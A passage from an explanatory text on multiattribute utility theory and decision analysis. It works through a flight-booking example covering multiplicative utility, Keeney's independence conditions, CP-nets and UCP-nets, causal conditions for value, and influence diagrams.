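The first two terms are the familiar sum. The third is a bonus for doing well on both attributes, or a deduction if its coefficient is negative. For the traveller, k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.7, so the bonus is 0.1 for a ticket that is both cheap and on time.

The formula saves no questions when there are only four outcomes, but with more levels the program can use it to predict the answers to questions it hasn't asked. Suppose the traveller gives a medium fare a utility of 0.6 on the cost scale and a half-hour delay a utility of 0.5 on the punctuality scale. A ticket with both then has a utility of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The program can test this by asking whether the traveller finds that ticket exactly as good as an even chance of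 the best or worst outcome.

### More attributes, and the constant K

The same formula has a form that extends to any number of attributes. Let K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂). Then

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂),

as one can check by multiplying out the right side. In the flight example, K = 0.1/0.14 = 5/7. A cheap fare contributes a factor of 1 + (5/7) × 0.2 = 8/7, being on time contributes 1 + (5/7) × 0.7 = 3/2, and an attribute at its worst level contributes 1. Subtracting 1 from the product and dividing by K gives back all four utilities:

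| Outcome | Cost factor | Punctuality factor | Product | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and on time | 8/7 | 3/2 | 12/7 | 1 |
| Expensive and on time | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 0.7 |
| Cheap and late | 8/7 | 1 | 8/7 | 0.2 |
| Expensive and late | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For n attributes, the multiplicative form is

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

When every attribute is at its best level, u and all the uᵢ equal 1, so K must satisfy

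1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ).

K = 0 always solves this equation, but unless the constants sum to 1, the right K is the nonzero solution greater than −1. For example, if another traveller has constants of 0.5 for punctuality, 0.2 for fare and 0.1 for legroom, K is about 1.1. With more attributes, a computer can find K by trial and error.

The sign of K shows how the attributes interact. Raising one attribute's uᵢ increases utility in proportion to the product of the other attributes' factors. If the constants sum to less than 1, K is positive and these factors grow as the other attributes improve, so the attributes reinforce each other. If the constants sum to more than 1, K lies between −1 and 0 and the factors shrink, so the attributes are substitutes. If the constants sum to 1, the attributes don't interact, and utility is an ordinary sum.

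Suppose a traveller must be able to reach the office during a flight, and a phone connection alone has a utility of 0.8 and e-mail alone 0.7. K is then about −0.89. E-mail adds 0.7 for someone without a phone connection but only 0.2 for someone who has one.

This traveller would rather have an even chance of phone only or e-mail only than an even chance of both or neither. This preference is called correlation aversion, and it doesn't follow from a general dislike of risk. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the counterexample that most people would rather gamble on a pair of shoes or nothing than be sure of a single shoe. A designer therefore has to find the sign of K by asking.

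### Which conditions are enough?

With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other. With more, the most direct requirement is that every group of attributes be utility independent of the rest, but six attributes would mean checking 62 groups. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) shows that a much shorter list is enough. It has as many conditions as there are attributes, and each involves only trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one.

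With three or more attributes, utility is either additive or multiplicative if two conditions hold for one of them, say fare. Fare must be utility independent of all the others, and each pair of fare and another attribute must be preferentially independent of the rest.

An example with fare, delay and legroom shows why these conditions are enough. In any lottery over fare and delay, we can replace each outcome with an equally good one that has no delay but a higher fare, assuming the range of fares is wide enough. Fare and delay are preferentially independent of legroom, so the same replacements work whatever the legroom. This leaves a lottery over fares alone, and preferences among such lotteries don't depend on legroom either. So fare and delay, as a pair, are utility independent of legroom. By the same argument, fare and legroom are utility independent of delay.

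Keeney then shows that if two overlapping groups of attributes are each utility independent of the rest, so are the attributes they share, the attributes that belong to only one of them, and the two groups combined. The two groups here share fare, so fare, delay and legroom are each utility independent of the rest, and so is the pair of delay and legroom. Every group of these attributes is therefore utility independent of the rest.

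The multiplicative form is still restrictive, because its single constant K applies to every pair of attributes. If fare and punctuality reinforce each other, punctuality and legroom must do so too, although legroom may well matter more when a flight is delayed on the runway for an hour. The traveller described earlier, who would pay to shorten a wait on hard benches but not in a comfortable lounge, can't have a multiplicative utility function, because comfort changes the trade-off between money and time.

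If each single attribute is utility independent of the others, but groups of attributes may not be, utility has the more general multilinear form. For three attributes, this is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃ + k₁₂u₁u₂ + k₁₃u₁u₃ + k₂₃u₂u₃ + k₁₂₃u₁u₂u₃.

Each pair now has its own constant, which may be positive or negative. For example, k₁₂ is the utility of having the first two attributes at their best and the third at its worst, minus k₁ and k₂. To find all the constants, one must know the utility of all 2ⁿ combinations of best and worst levels.

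Douwe Yntema and Laura Klem used the multilinear form in their 1965 paper *Telling a Computer How to Evaluate Multidimensional Situations*. Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) describes how they asked 20 US Air Force pilots to judge the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. After measuring each pilot's utilities, they compared the formula's choices with the pilot's own in 40 pairs of situations and found the results satisfactory. Three attributes have only eight combinations of best and worst levels, so the extra work was manageable.

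### Asking the questions

To use the multiplicative form, the program first fixes the worst and best level of each attribute and checks the independence conditions. It tests whether fare is utility independent by finding the traveller's certainty equivalent for an even chance of the lowest or highest fare, then asking again with a different delay and legroom. It tests whether the trade-off between fare and delay depends on legroom by asking how much more the traveller would pay to avoid an hour's delay at different levels of legroom. One clear change in the answers is enough to reject a condition, but a few consistent answers don't prove that it holds everywhere.

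Next, the program measures each uᵢ with standard gambles in which only that attribute varies. It also uses standard gambles to measure the scaling constants. For punctuality's constant, the sure outcome is a flight that is on time but worst on every other attribute. Finally, the program solves for K and tests the formula on a few tickets it has not yet asked about.

For six attributes with five levels each, not counting the checks, the number of questions depends on the formula:

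| Formula | Questions about levels | Questions about constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Multiplicative | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Multilinear | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| None | | | 15,623 |

The multiplicative form needs one more question than a sum because its constants don't have to sum to 1. The program must not rescale them to sum to 1, as it would the weights from swing weighting, because their total determines K.

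Small errors in the constants can therefore change the sign of K. If the traveller had answered 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.7 and 0.2, the constants would sum to 1 and the interaction would disappear. Checking the sign directly with the pair of lotteries that tests additive independence is safer. K is positive if the traveller prefers the best-or-worst lottery.

People without mathematical training can answer such questions. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney interviewed the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and who had a liberal arts degree but no scientific training. The two attributes were the percentage of requested blood that was out of stock and the percentage of blood that expired unused. Keeney confirmed that each was utility independent of the other and obtained a utility function that seemed to represent the nurse's preferences reasonably well.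 From this and later cases, he came to suspect that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education.

### Mexico City's airport

The best-known application of the multiplicative form began in 1971, when Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on developing Mexico City's airports for the rest of the century. The main sites were the existing airport at Texcoco and a possible new one at Zumpango, farther from the city. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville worked with the ministry to compare strategies that assigned domestic, international and military aircraft to different sites. *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney, 1973) lists six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, noise, social disruption and travel time to the airport.

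The analysts measured the utility function of Mexico's Director of Airports. With six attributes, Keeney's conditions require five checks on trade-offs and one on lotteries. To check a trade-off, the analysts might ask how much extra travel time the director would accept for a given gain in safety, and then ask again with a different level of noise.

The director's scaling constants were 0.60 for capacity, 0.48 for cost, 0.35 for safety, 0.18 each for social disruption and noise, and 0.10 for access time. They sum to 1.89, which makes K about −0.88, so the attributes were substitutes. For example, a strategy with the best cost and capacity but the worst of everything else has a utility of 0.60 + 0.48 − 0.88 × 0.60 × 0.48, or about 0.83. If the analysts had used an additive utility function, with each constant divided by the total, the same strategy would have scored 0.57.

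The ministry had favoured moving to Zumpango at once but later recommended developing the site in stages. By then the analysts had built a second model, which also covered political effects, prestige and how easily the government could change course. Keeney reports that the work had a major effect on the ministry's recommendations, but that its influence on the final decision was unclear.

These accounts come from the analysts themselves, and *Airport Development for Mexico City* (Keeney and Raiffa, 2014) presents the study partly as a demonstration of their methods. It is also hard to see why one official's utilities should settle the matter. A score of 0.83 for an airport with the worst possible safety and noise may accurately reflect the director's preferences, but people living under the flight path might score it much lower. A study of nuclear power sites in New England at about the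 same time addressed this by measuring separate utility functions for environmentalists, power companies, regulators and local groups, which shows their disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

### When utility independence fails

Utility independence can fail even when preferences are very simple. Suppose a worker will be paid both this year and next, cares only about the total, and has Bernoulli's logarithmic utility for it. With this utility, a person becomes less averse to a given risk as wealth grows, so the worker values a gamble over this year's pay more when next year's pay is higher. This year's pay is therefore not utility independent of next year's, and even the multilinear form doesn't fit.

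One remedy is to build the utility function in two steps. First find an ordinal value function V that ranks the sure outcomes, then measure a utility function over V alone:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = U(V(x₁, …, xₙ)).

In the worker's case, V is total pay and U is the logarithm. Every question about risk now concerns a single quantity, so no independence condition is needed. In Abbas's example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the best thickness of peanut butter depends on the thickness of the jelly. One can still assign each sandwich a dollar value and then measure risk aversion for dollars.

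The same method shows how values can add while utilities multiply. If the worker instead has exponential utility, the utility of total pay is 1 − exp(−(x + y)/R), whose exponential term is the product of exp(−x/R) and exp(−y/R). Each year's pay is then utility independent of the other's, and K is negative.

The difficulty is finding V. Nahas (1977) observes in *Preference Modeling of Utility Surfaces* that working out trade-offs among many attributes can be as hard as measuring utility directly. He finds the method most useful when an economic model can supply the trade-offs. The method also doesn't allow a separate choice of risk attitude for each attribute, because V and U together determine them all.

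Another remedy is to redefine the attributes. Suppose a traveller who arrives late has to pay for a hotel. The traveller's attitude to a risky fare may then depend on the delay, because the hotel uses up part of the budget. Replacing the fare with the total cost of the trip, including the hotel, may remove the dependence. This is often the easiest remedy to try, and it also prevents double counting. Abbas notes that a house buyer usually cares about maintenance costs only as part of the total cost, so they shouldn't be a separate attribute.

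If neither remedy works, the designer can allow preferences to change in a limited way. A house buyer may prefer a house of reliable quality when poor and a riskier one when rich, but is unlikely to switch back after getting even richer. Abbas and David Bell call quality one-switch independent of wealth if, for any two lotteries over quality, increasing wealth reverses the preference at most once. The utility curve for quality at any level of wealth is then a weighted average of the curves at the lowest and highest levels. The designer needs to measure only those two curves and how the weights and the scale change with wealth.

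Utility copulas are more flexible. In statistics, a copula is a function that combines the separate distributions of several variables into a joint distribution. Abbas uses the same idea to combine separate utility curves. For two attributes, let v₁ and v₂ be the utility curves for each attribute when the other is at its best, both scaled from 0 to 1. One family of copulas gives

u = aψ⁻¹[ψ(l₁ + (1 − l₁)v₁) × ψ(l₂ + (1 − l₂)v₂)] + 1 − a,

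where ψ is an increasing function from 0 to 1, ψ⁻¹ is its inverse, and a, l₁ and l₂ are constants that make the formula match the measured utilities of the two mixed outcomes. If ψ(v) = v, the result is the multiplicative form. Other choices of ψ keep the same two curves but let each attribute's curve change shape as the other attribute gets worse. For two attributes, this family works only when the utilities of the mixed outcomes sum to less than 1, as the traveller's do, and Abbas gives another for sums above 1.

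In Abbas's example, the mixed outcomes have utilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and ψ(v) = (1 − e⁻ᵛ)/(1 − e⁻¹). When v₁ and v₂ are both 0.5, the copula gives a utility of about 0.42, compared with 0.40 from the multiplicative form. ψ doesn't correspond to any simple statement about preferences that the traveller could confirm or deny, so the designer has to ask about some intermediate outcomes and choose the function that fits the answers.

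It is not clear how often this extra work is worthwhile. Keeney thought that the additive and multiplicative forms may be good approximations even when their conditions don't hold exactly. Abbas reports a sensitivity analysis in which wrongly assuming the multiplicative form led to the wrong choice in about 25 percent of decisions, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The two views are compatible if most of the mistakes are between options of nearly equal utility, because the percentage of wrong choices doesn't show how much utility they lose. For a particular problem, a designer can compute the decision with several plausible formulas and ask more questions only if the best action differs between them. However, a formula that leads to the right action may still give the wrong value for information.

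## How can a graph record which attributes interact?

Many people's preferences don't fit the multiplicative form but are simpler than the multilinear form allows, because only a few of the attributes interact. For example, access to an airport lounge is worth more to a traveller who gets stuck at a connection than to one who doesn't, but its value may not depend on the fare. Utility can then be a sum of terms that each cover a small group of attributes, and a graph can show the groups.

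### Sums over overlapping groups

Suppose some tickets include lounge access, which adds 0.1 to the traveller's utility if the flight is late and nothing if it is on time. Tickets without it keep the four utilities already measured, so a cheap, late flight is worth 0.2 without the lounge and 0.3 with it. The traveller's utility is then

u = f(cost, punctuality) + g(punctuality, lounge).

The two groups overlap, because punctuality belongs to both. Groups of attributes are generalised additively independent if the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each group the same joint probabilities. In 1967 Fishburn proved that this condition holds exactly when utility is a sum with one term for each group. The traveller passes the following test:

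| Lottery | Half the time | Otherwise | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cheap, late, lounge (0.3) | Expensive, late, no lounge (0) | 0.15 |
| Second | Cheap, late, no lounge (0.2) | Expensive, late, lounge (0.1) | 0.15 |

Both lotteries give an even chance of a cheap, late trip or an expensive, late one, and an even chance of a late trip with a lounge or a late trip without one. They differ only in whether the low fare comes with the lounge.

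Such pairs of lotteries also show where the sum comes from. Let x, y and z be levels of cost, punctuality and lounge access, and let x₀ and z₀ be reference levels. An even chance of (x, y, z) or (x₀, y, z₀) gives each group the same probabilities as an even chance of (x, y, z₀) or (x₀, y, z). The expected utilities must therefore be equal, which means that

u(x, y, z) = u(x, y, z₀) + [u(x₀, y, z) − u(x₀, y, z₀)].

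The first term depends only on cost and punctuality, and the bracket depends only on punctuality and the lounge.

The graph removes more entries as the number of attributes grows. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, each of which may need its own utility. If the attributes form a chain in which only neighbours interact, nine tables of four entries are enough, for a total of 36. Expected utility is also easier to calculate, because the program needs only the probabilities for each neighbouring pair.

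### Drawing the graph

In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, first published in 1995, Bacchus and Grove (2013) represent each attribute as a node. They omit the edge between two attributes if the agent doesn't care how those two are correlated once all the others are fixed. The traveller's graph is a chain connecting cost to punctuality and punctuality to the lounge.

They prove that every utility function has a graph that captures all such independence exactly. When three sets of attributes together include every attribute, fixing the third set makes the first two additively independent if and only if every path between the first two passes through the third. Each term of the sum corresponds to one of the graph's maximal cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all connected to one another and are not part of a larger such group.

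The graph can still miss some structure. If utility is f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), the graph joins every pair of attributes, which implies a single table for all three. With ten levels per attribute, that table has 1,000 entries, while the three smaller tables have 300 in total. Fishburn's condition on lotteries can identify the simpler form, but Bacchus and Grove doubt that anyone could discover it by asking about those lotteries directly. A hypergraph can record the difference because one edge can join more than two nodes. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) uses one for automated negotiation, with a separate edge for each group of issues that interact.

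### Rankings without numbers

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give utilities. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) shows how to record such preferences in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Each attribute has a table that ranks its levels, and arrows run to the attribute from any others that can change this ranking. Each ranking applies only when other things are equal, so someone who prefers round dining tables to square ones may still prefer a solid square one to a flimsy round one.

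In one of their examples, a diner prefers meat to fish as the main course. The diner prefers fish soup before meat and vegetable soup before fish, and prefers white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. The arrows therefore run from main course to soup to wine. The table lists all eight dinners with two sets of illustrative utilities. Both sets give 2 points for the preferred soup and 1 for the preferred wine, but meat adds 4 points in the first set and 2.5 in the second.

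| Main course | Soup | Wine | Utility if meat is worth 4 | Utility if meat is worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Fish | White | 7 | 5.5 |
| Meat | Fish | Red | 6 | 4.5 |
| Meat | Vegetable | Red | 5 | 3.5 |
| Meat | Vegetable | White | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fish | Vegetable | Red | 3 | 3 |
| Fish | Vegetable | White | 2 | 2 |
| Fish | Fish | White | 1 | 1 |
| Fish | Fish | Red | 0 | 0 |

The CP-net contains no numbers, but it determines the order of every pair of dinners except the fourth and fifth. The fourth has the better main course, and the fifth has the better soup and wine for its main course. Both columns of utilities are consistent with the CP-net, but they rank these two dinners differently.

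To find the best dinner, a program chooses the best main course, then the best soup to go with it, then the best wine to go with the soup. If the arrows don't form a loop, this takes one pass through the network, however many attributes there are.

Checking whether the CP-net implies that one outcome is better than another, called a dominance query, can take much longer. The program has to look for a series of changes from the worse outcome to the better one, each of which improves a single attribute given the current levels of its parents. For example, it can show that meat with vegetable soup and red wine is better than fish with fish soup and white wine by changing the soup, then the wine, then the main course. In a network without loops, the CP-net implies the preference if and only if such a series exists.

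If every attribute has two levels and the arrows form a tree, the search takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of attributes. But Boutilier and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for networks with at most one directed path between any two attributes, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the network may contain loops, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Checking whether such a network contradicts itself is equally hard.

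A booking site can avoid dominance queries if it only has to list tickets in a sensible order. If the CP-net has no loops, the site can quickly sort any set of outcomes into an order that never contradicts it. But this doesn't help much in choosing between the two flights. Neither cost nor punctuality changes how the traveller ranks the other, so the network has no arrows and can't compare the expensive flight that is on time with the cheap one that is late. It also doesn't rank lotteries.

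### Adding the numbers back

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013; first published in 2001) introduced the UCP-net, which keeps the arrows of a CP-net but replaces each ranking with utilities. The total utility is the sum of one term for each attribute, and each term depends on that attribute and its parents. Either column of utilities in the dinner table, together with the arrows, is a UCP-net.

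The numbers must also be consistent with the rankings. Vegetable soup is the preferred soup with fish but not with meat, so a diner having vegetable soup loses 2 points on the soup by switching from fish to meat. Meat must therefore be worth at least 2 points more than fish, or fish would sometimes score higher with everything else the same. In general, improving an attribute must gain at least as much as it could lose through that attribute's children. A program can check this by looking at each attribute, its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

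This requirement preserves the quick search for the best outcome, while the numbers make it easy to compare any two:

| Model | Comparing two sure outcomes | Finding the best outcome | Comparing lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over overlapping groups | Add up two totals | Slow if many groups overlap | Yes |
| CP-net | Sometimes impossible, and may be slow | One pass | No |
| UCP-net | Add up two totals | One pass | Yes |

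However, some preferences don't fit a UCP-net. A traveller who wants the same airline both ways might give utilities of 9 and 8 to the two matching trips and 1 and 2 to the mixed ones. The better outbound airline then depends on the return airline and vice versa, so the arrows would form a loop, which a UCP-net doesn't allow. The designer can treat the two bookings as one attribute with four levels, which works well as long as such clusters stay small. An ordinary sum over groups doesn't have this restriction on loops. The terms of either model can become separate utility nodes in an influence diagram.

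### Asking about one group at a time

The terms of such a sum have no meaning by themselves. Suppose the program adds 1 to both of the traveller's late entries in f and subtracts 1 from both late entries in g. Every ticket's utility stays the same, but f now gives 1 to an expensive, late ticket and 0.7 to an expensive, punctual one, as if the traveller liked being late. For the same reason, the 36 entries in the chain of ten attributes contain only 20 independent numbers. A program can't simply ask for the entries of f, because infinitely many versions of f fit the same preferences.

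*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012, first published in 2005) solves this by anchoring the terms. The program chooses a default level for every attribute. For each group of attributes, it then picks a top and a bottom outcome, usually the best and worst possible when all attributes outside the group are at their default levels.

Next, the program measures the other combinations within each group by standard gambles between the group's top and bottom. Each question must hold the group's neighbours at their default levels. These are the attributes that share another group with one of its members. The question can leave out the remaining attributes, because their terms are the same on both sides and cancel. In the chain of ten, no question of this kind involves more than four attributes.

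Finally, the program puts all the groups on one scale by asking for the utilities of their tops and bottoms. These questions do involve complete outcomes, but each group needs only two, or one if the default is the worst outcome.

For the traveller, let the default be an expensive, late flight without a lounge. The program has already asked about the gambles on cost and punctuality. For the gambles on punctuality and the lounge, it fixes the cost at expensive, so the top outcome is an expensive, punctual flight, with a utility of 0.7, and the bottom outcome is the default, with a utility of 0. The traveller finds a late flight with a lounge as good as a one in seven chance of the top outcome, so its utility is 0.1. The earlier formula then combines the groups, giving a cheap, punctual flight with a lounge a utility of 1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 1. The subtraction avoids counting punctuality twice.

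Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on car rentals, with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible combinations. Their model had 13 groups of attributes and 378 numbers to learn. The program asked simulated customers yes-or-no questions, choosing each for how much the answer was likely to improve its recommendation. After 50 questions, it had cut the loss from recommending the wrong car by at least half. Randomly chosen questions cut it by at most 20 percent, even after 100. But the simulated customers never made mistakes, and the program was given the groups from the start. Finding the groups for a real person was still an open problem.

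### Should causes determine the groups?

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using causal knowledge to find them. The proposal depends on a definition of conditional value as a difference:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

This is the utility that x adds once y is given. If "on time" alone means an expensive on-time flight, then a low fare adds 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to an on-time flight, but only 0.2 to a late one. Adding a constant to every utility leaves these differences unchanged. Vassend proves that, under mild conditions, no other definition works properly when the scale of utility changes.

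The usual causal Markov condition applies to probability in a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Once we know a variable's direct causes, its probability doesn't depend on any other variable except its effects. Vassend's condition for value swaps the roles of causes and effects. Once we know a variable's direct effects, called its children, what it adds to utility doesn't depend on any other variable except its causes.

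In Vassend's example, a doctor may give a patient an antibiotic, which can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. Both outcomes affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. A risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Once the doctor knows whether the symptoms eased and whether there was a reaction, the risk factor should make no difference to the value of having given the antibiotic. It still matters when the doctor is deciding whether to give the drug, because it changes the probability of a reaction and therefore the expected utility of giving it.

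The condition applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables. If the doctor left out the adverse reaction, the graph would wrongly imply that the risk factor was irrelevant to the antibiotic's value. Similarly, someone may value orange juice without regard to their medication until they learn the two together cause a nasty side effect.

When the condition holds, total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term gives that variable's value conditional on its children. The terms cover overlapping groups of variables, so the causal graph supplies the structure that Braziunas and Boutilier had to assume. The graph also shows which questions to ask again when circumstances change. If a second drug prevents adverse reactions, the arrows into "adverse reaction" disappear, and only the terms for its former causes need revising.

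On the standard view, a utility function records whatever dependencies a person happens to have, and there is no arguing about taste. Vassend answers that we do criticise some dependencies. If a headache pill turns out to have no effect, the value of taking it should no longer depend on whether one has a headache. More formally, Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions:

- Given a variable's children, its more distant effects don't change what the variable itself adds to utility.
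- An intervention doesn't change the utilities for parts of the graph that it leaves alone.
- Given all the effects of an intervention, its value doesn't depend on anything it can't affect.

The third assumption is the easiest to dispute. Suppose the police use fabricated evidence to convict someone who did commit the crime. Vassend allows a variable's causes to matter, such as the motive behind an act, but here the crime didn't cause the punishment. So once we know the punishment's effects, the condition makes guilt irrelevant to the punishment's value. Many people would say that punishing an innocent person is still worse.

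The condition is also hard to apply because someone can always invent another shared effect. The traveller values a low fare more when the flight is on time, although neither causes the other. Without a shared effect in the graph, the condition would require their values simply to be added together. The money saved might pay for a dinner in town that a late traveller would miss, in which case the dinner belongs in the graph. But if "feeling satisfied with the trip" also counts as a shared effect, the condition can fit any interaction. The condition is more useful for deciding what to ask. When a traveller's answers show an interaction that the causal graph doesn't explain, the program can ask for the reason before deciding whether to change the graph or keep the interaction as a matter of taste.

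## What does an influence diagram say?

An influence diagram, or decision network, is a graph that combines the traveller's utilities with the program's options, the probabilities, and what the program will have observed when it chooses. It is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utilities.

### Nodes and arrows

An arrow has a different meaning depending on the kind of node it points to:

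| Node | Usual shape | What an arrow into it means | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Oval | Its probabilities depend on the parent | A probability for each of its values, given each combination of its parents' values |
| Decision | Rectangle | The agent knows the parent's value when it chooses | None, only a list of options |
| Utility | Diamond | The utility depends on the parent | A utility for each combination of its parents' values |

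An arrow into a decision node is an information arc. If there are several utility nodes, the agent's utility is their sum.

Decision nodes have no probabilities because the agent chooses what to do. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that a designer can therefore add or remove an information arc without changing any of the numbers in the diagram.

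The simplest diagram of the flight example has a rectangle for the ticket, an oval for the disruption and a diamond for utility, with arrows from the ticket and the disruption to utility. The disruption has a probability of 0.5. The utility table gives 0.7 for the direct flight in either case, and gives the connecting flight 1 without a disruption and 0.2 with one. There is no arrow from the ticket to the disruption because the program's choice doesn't affect the chance of a disruption, and none from the disruption to the ticket because the program has to book before it finds out whether there is one.

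A more detailed version adds nodes for cost and punctuality between these nodes. The ticket determines the cost, the ticket and the disruption determine punctuality, and utility depends only on cost and punctuality. The utility table now contains the traveller's four measured utilities. This version separates facts about flights from facts about the traveller, so the program can serve someone else by replacing only the utility table.

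Now suppose the program sees a forecast before booking, and the forecast is right 80 percent of the time whether or not there will be a disruption. The diagram gains an oval for the forecast, an arrow from the disruption to the forecast, and an information arc from the forecast to the ticket.

These arrows don't show a sequence of events. The program sees the forecast before any disruption happens, but the arrow runs from the disruption to the forecast because the number we have is the forecast's accuracy. The program knows only the values of the ticket node's own parents, so it doesn't know whether there will be a disruption, even though a path runs from disruption to forecast to ticket. Shachter warns against reading a diagram as a flow chart, and against assuming that the arrows into a decision show everything it depends on. The best ticket also depends on the utilities and on the forecast's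 accuracy.

### Strategies

A policy is a rule for one decision node that gives an option for every combination of its parents' values. A strategy consists of one policy for each decision. Without the forecast, the ticket node has no parents, so there are only two strategies, one for each ticket. With the forecast, there are four:

- Buy the direct ticket whatever the forecast.
- Buy the connecting ticket whatever the forecast.
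- Buy the direct ticket only if the forecast predicts a disruption.
- Buy the direct ticket only if the forecast predicts no disruption.

A decision with k options and m possible combinations of its parents' values has kᵐ policies. With two options and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits.

Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, define the expected utility of a strategy by treating each policy as a probability table, with a 1 for the option it selects and a 0 for the others. The diagram then works like an ordinary Bayesian network, and multiplying the table entries for a complete state of affairs x gives its probability under strategy s, Pₛ(x). If the utility nodes are U₁ to Uₘ, the expected utility is

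EU(s) = Σₓ Pₛ(x) [U₁(x) + … + Uₘ(x)].

For the strategy of buying the direct ticket only if the forecast predicts a disruption, four states of affairs have a probability above zero:

| Disruption | Forecast | Ticket | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No disruption | Connecting | 0.4 | 1 |
| No | Disruption | Direct | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Yes | No disruption | Connecting | 0.1 | 0.2 |
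| Yes | Disruption | Direct | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The expected utility is 0.4 + 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.28 = 0.77. Algorithms can find the best strategy without calculating this sum for every strategy.

### Diagrams and decision trees

A decision tree represents the same problem with branches in the order the agent meets them. The flight tree splits on the forecast, then on the ticket, then on the disruption, and has eight endpoints. Because the forecast comes first, the tree needs the probability of each forecast (0.5) and the probability of a disruption after each forecast (0.2 or 0.8). Calculating these from the diagram's probabilities requires Bayes' rule.

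Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of endpoints in a decision tree, so a tree with 20 such variables has more than a million endpoints. In an influence diagram with the same kind of variables and no more than two parents per node, each chance node needs at most four probabilities, however many nodes there are. The diagram stays this compact only if few arrows lead into each chance node, since one with 20 yes-or-no parents would need more than a million probabilities.

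Trees also make independence hard to see. The disruption appears four times in the flight tree, once for each combination of forecast and ticket, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. A reader has to compare these numbers to discover that the ticket doesn't affect the chance of disruption. The diagram shows this directly, because it has no arrow from the ticket to the disruption.

Trees are better for asymmetric problems, in which an earlier choice or event changes which later ones are possible. *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* (2013) explains that a diagram can represent such a problem only with artificial values and probabilities of 0 or 1. In one of Shachter's examples, doctors decide whether to take a brain biopsy from a patient who may have herpes encephalitis. The node for the biopsy's result needs the value "not available" in case they don't take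 one.

The same happens if the booking program has to decide whether to buy the forecast. The forecast has three values (disruption, no disruption and not available), and the ticket node has two parents, the purchase and the forecast. Their values have six combinations, but three are impossible, such as getting a forecast without buying it. The ticket node therefore has 64 policies, but only eight of them differ in a way that could matter. A tree leaves out the impossible branches, so it has 12 endpoints instead of 24.

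According to *Structuring conditional relationships in influence diagrams* (1993), many analysts prefer trees for highly asymmetric problems. Koller and Milch add in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001) that a naive diagram of such a problem can be exponentially larger than the tree. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy review several extensions that deal with this, including one that uses small trees to describe the probabilities inside a node.

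### Where the notation came from

Analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* (2006) reports that there were too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The analysts originally wanted smaller trees with fewer probabilities, but found the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers.

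Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice described the notation in a 1976 report to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Ronald Howard and James Matheson then wrote what became the standard reference, a 1981 technical report. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, says that readers had trouble finding copies until a journal published it in 2005. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and "people in all walks of life" can understand.

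Researchers disagree somewhat about how much influence diagrams mattered to AI. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of Bayesian networks, thinks the original version had only a mild influence on research in automated reasoning. In *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), he attributes this to the lack of a formal basis for splitting probabilities into separate tables, constructing a graph systematically, encoding independence explicitly and calculating efficiently. Researchers defined Bayesian networks by these features from the start, and Pearl argues that this is why the field adopted them instead. In *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Craig Boutilier, one of the inventors of CP-nets, sees a "substantial impact" on AI, though some of it was indirect.

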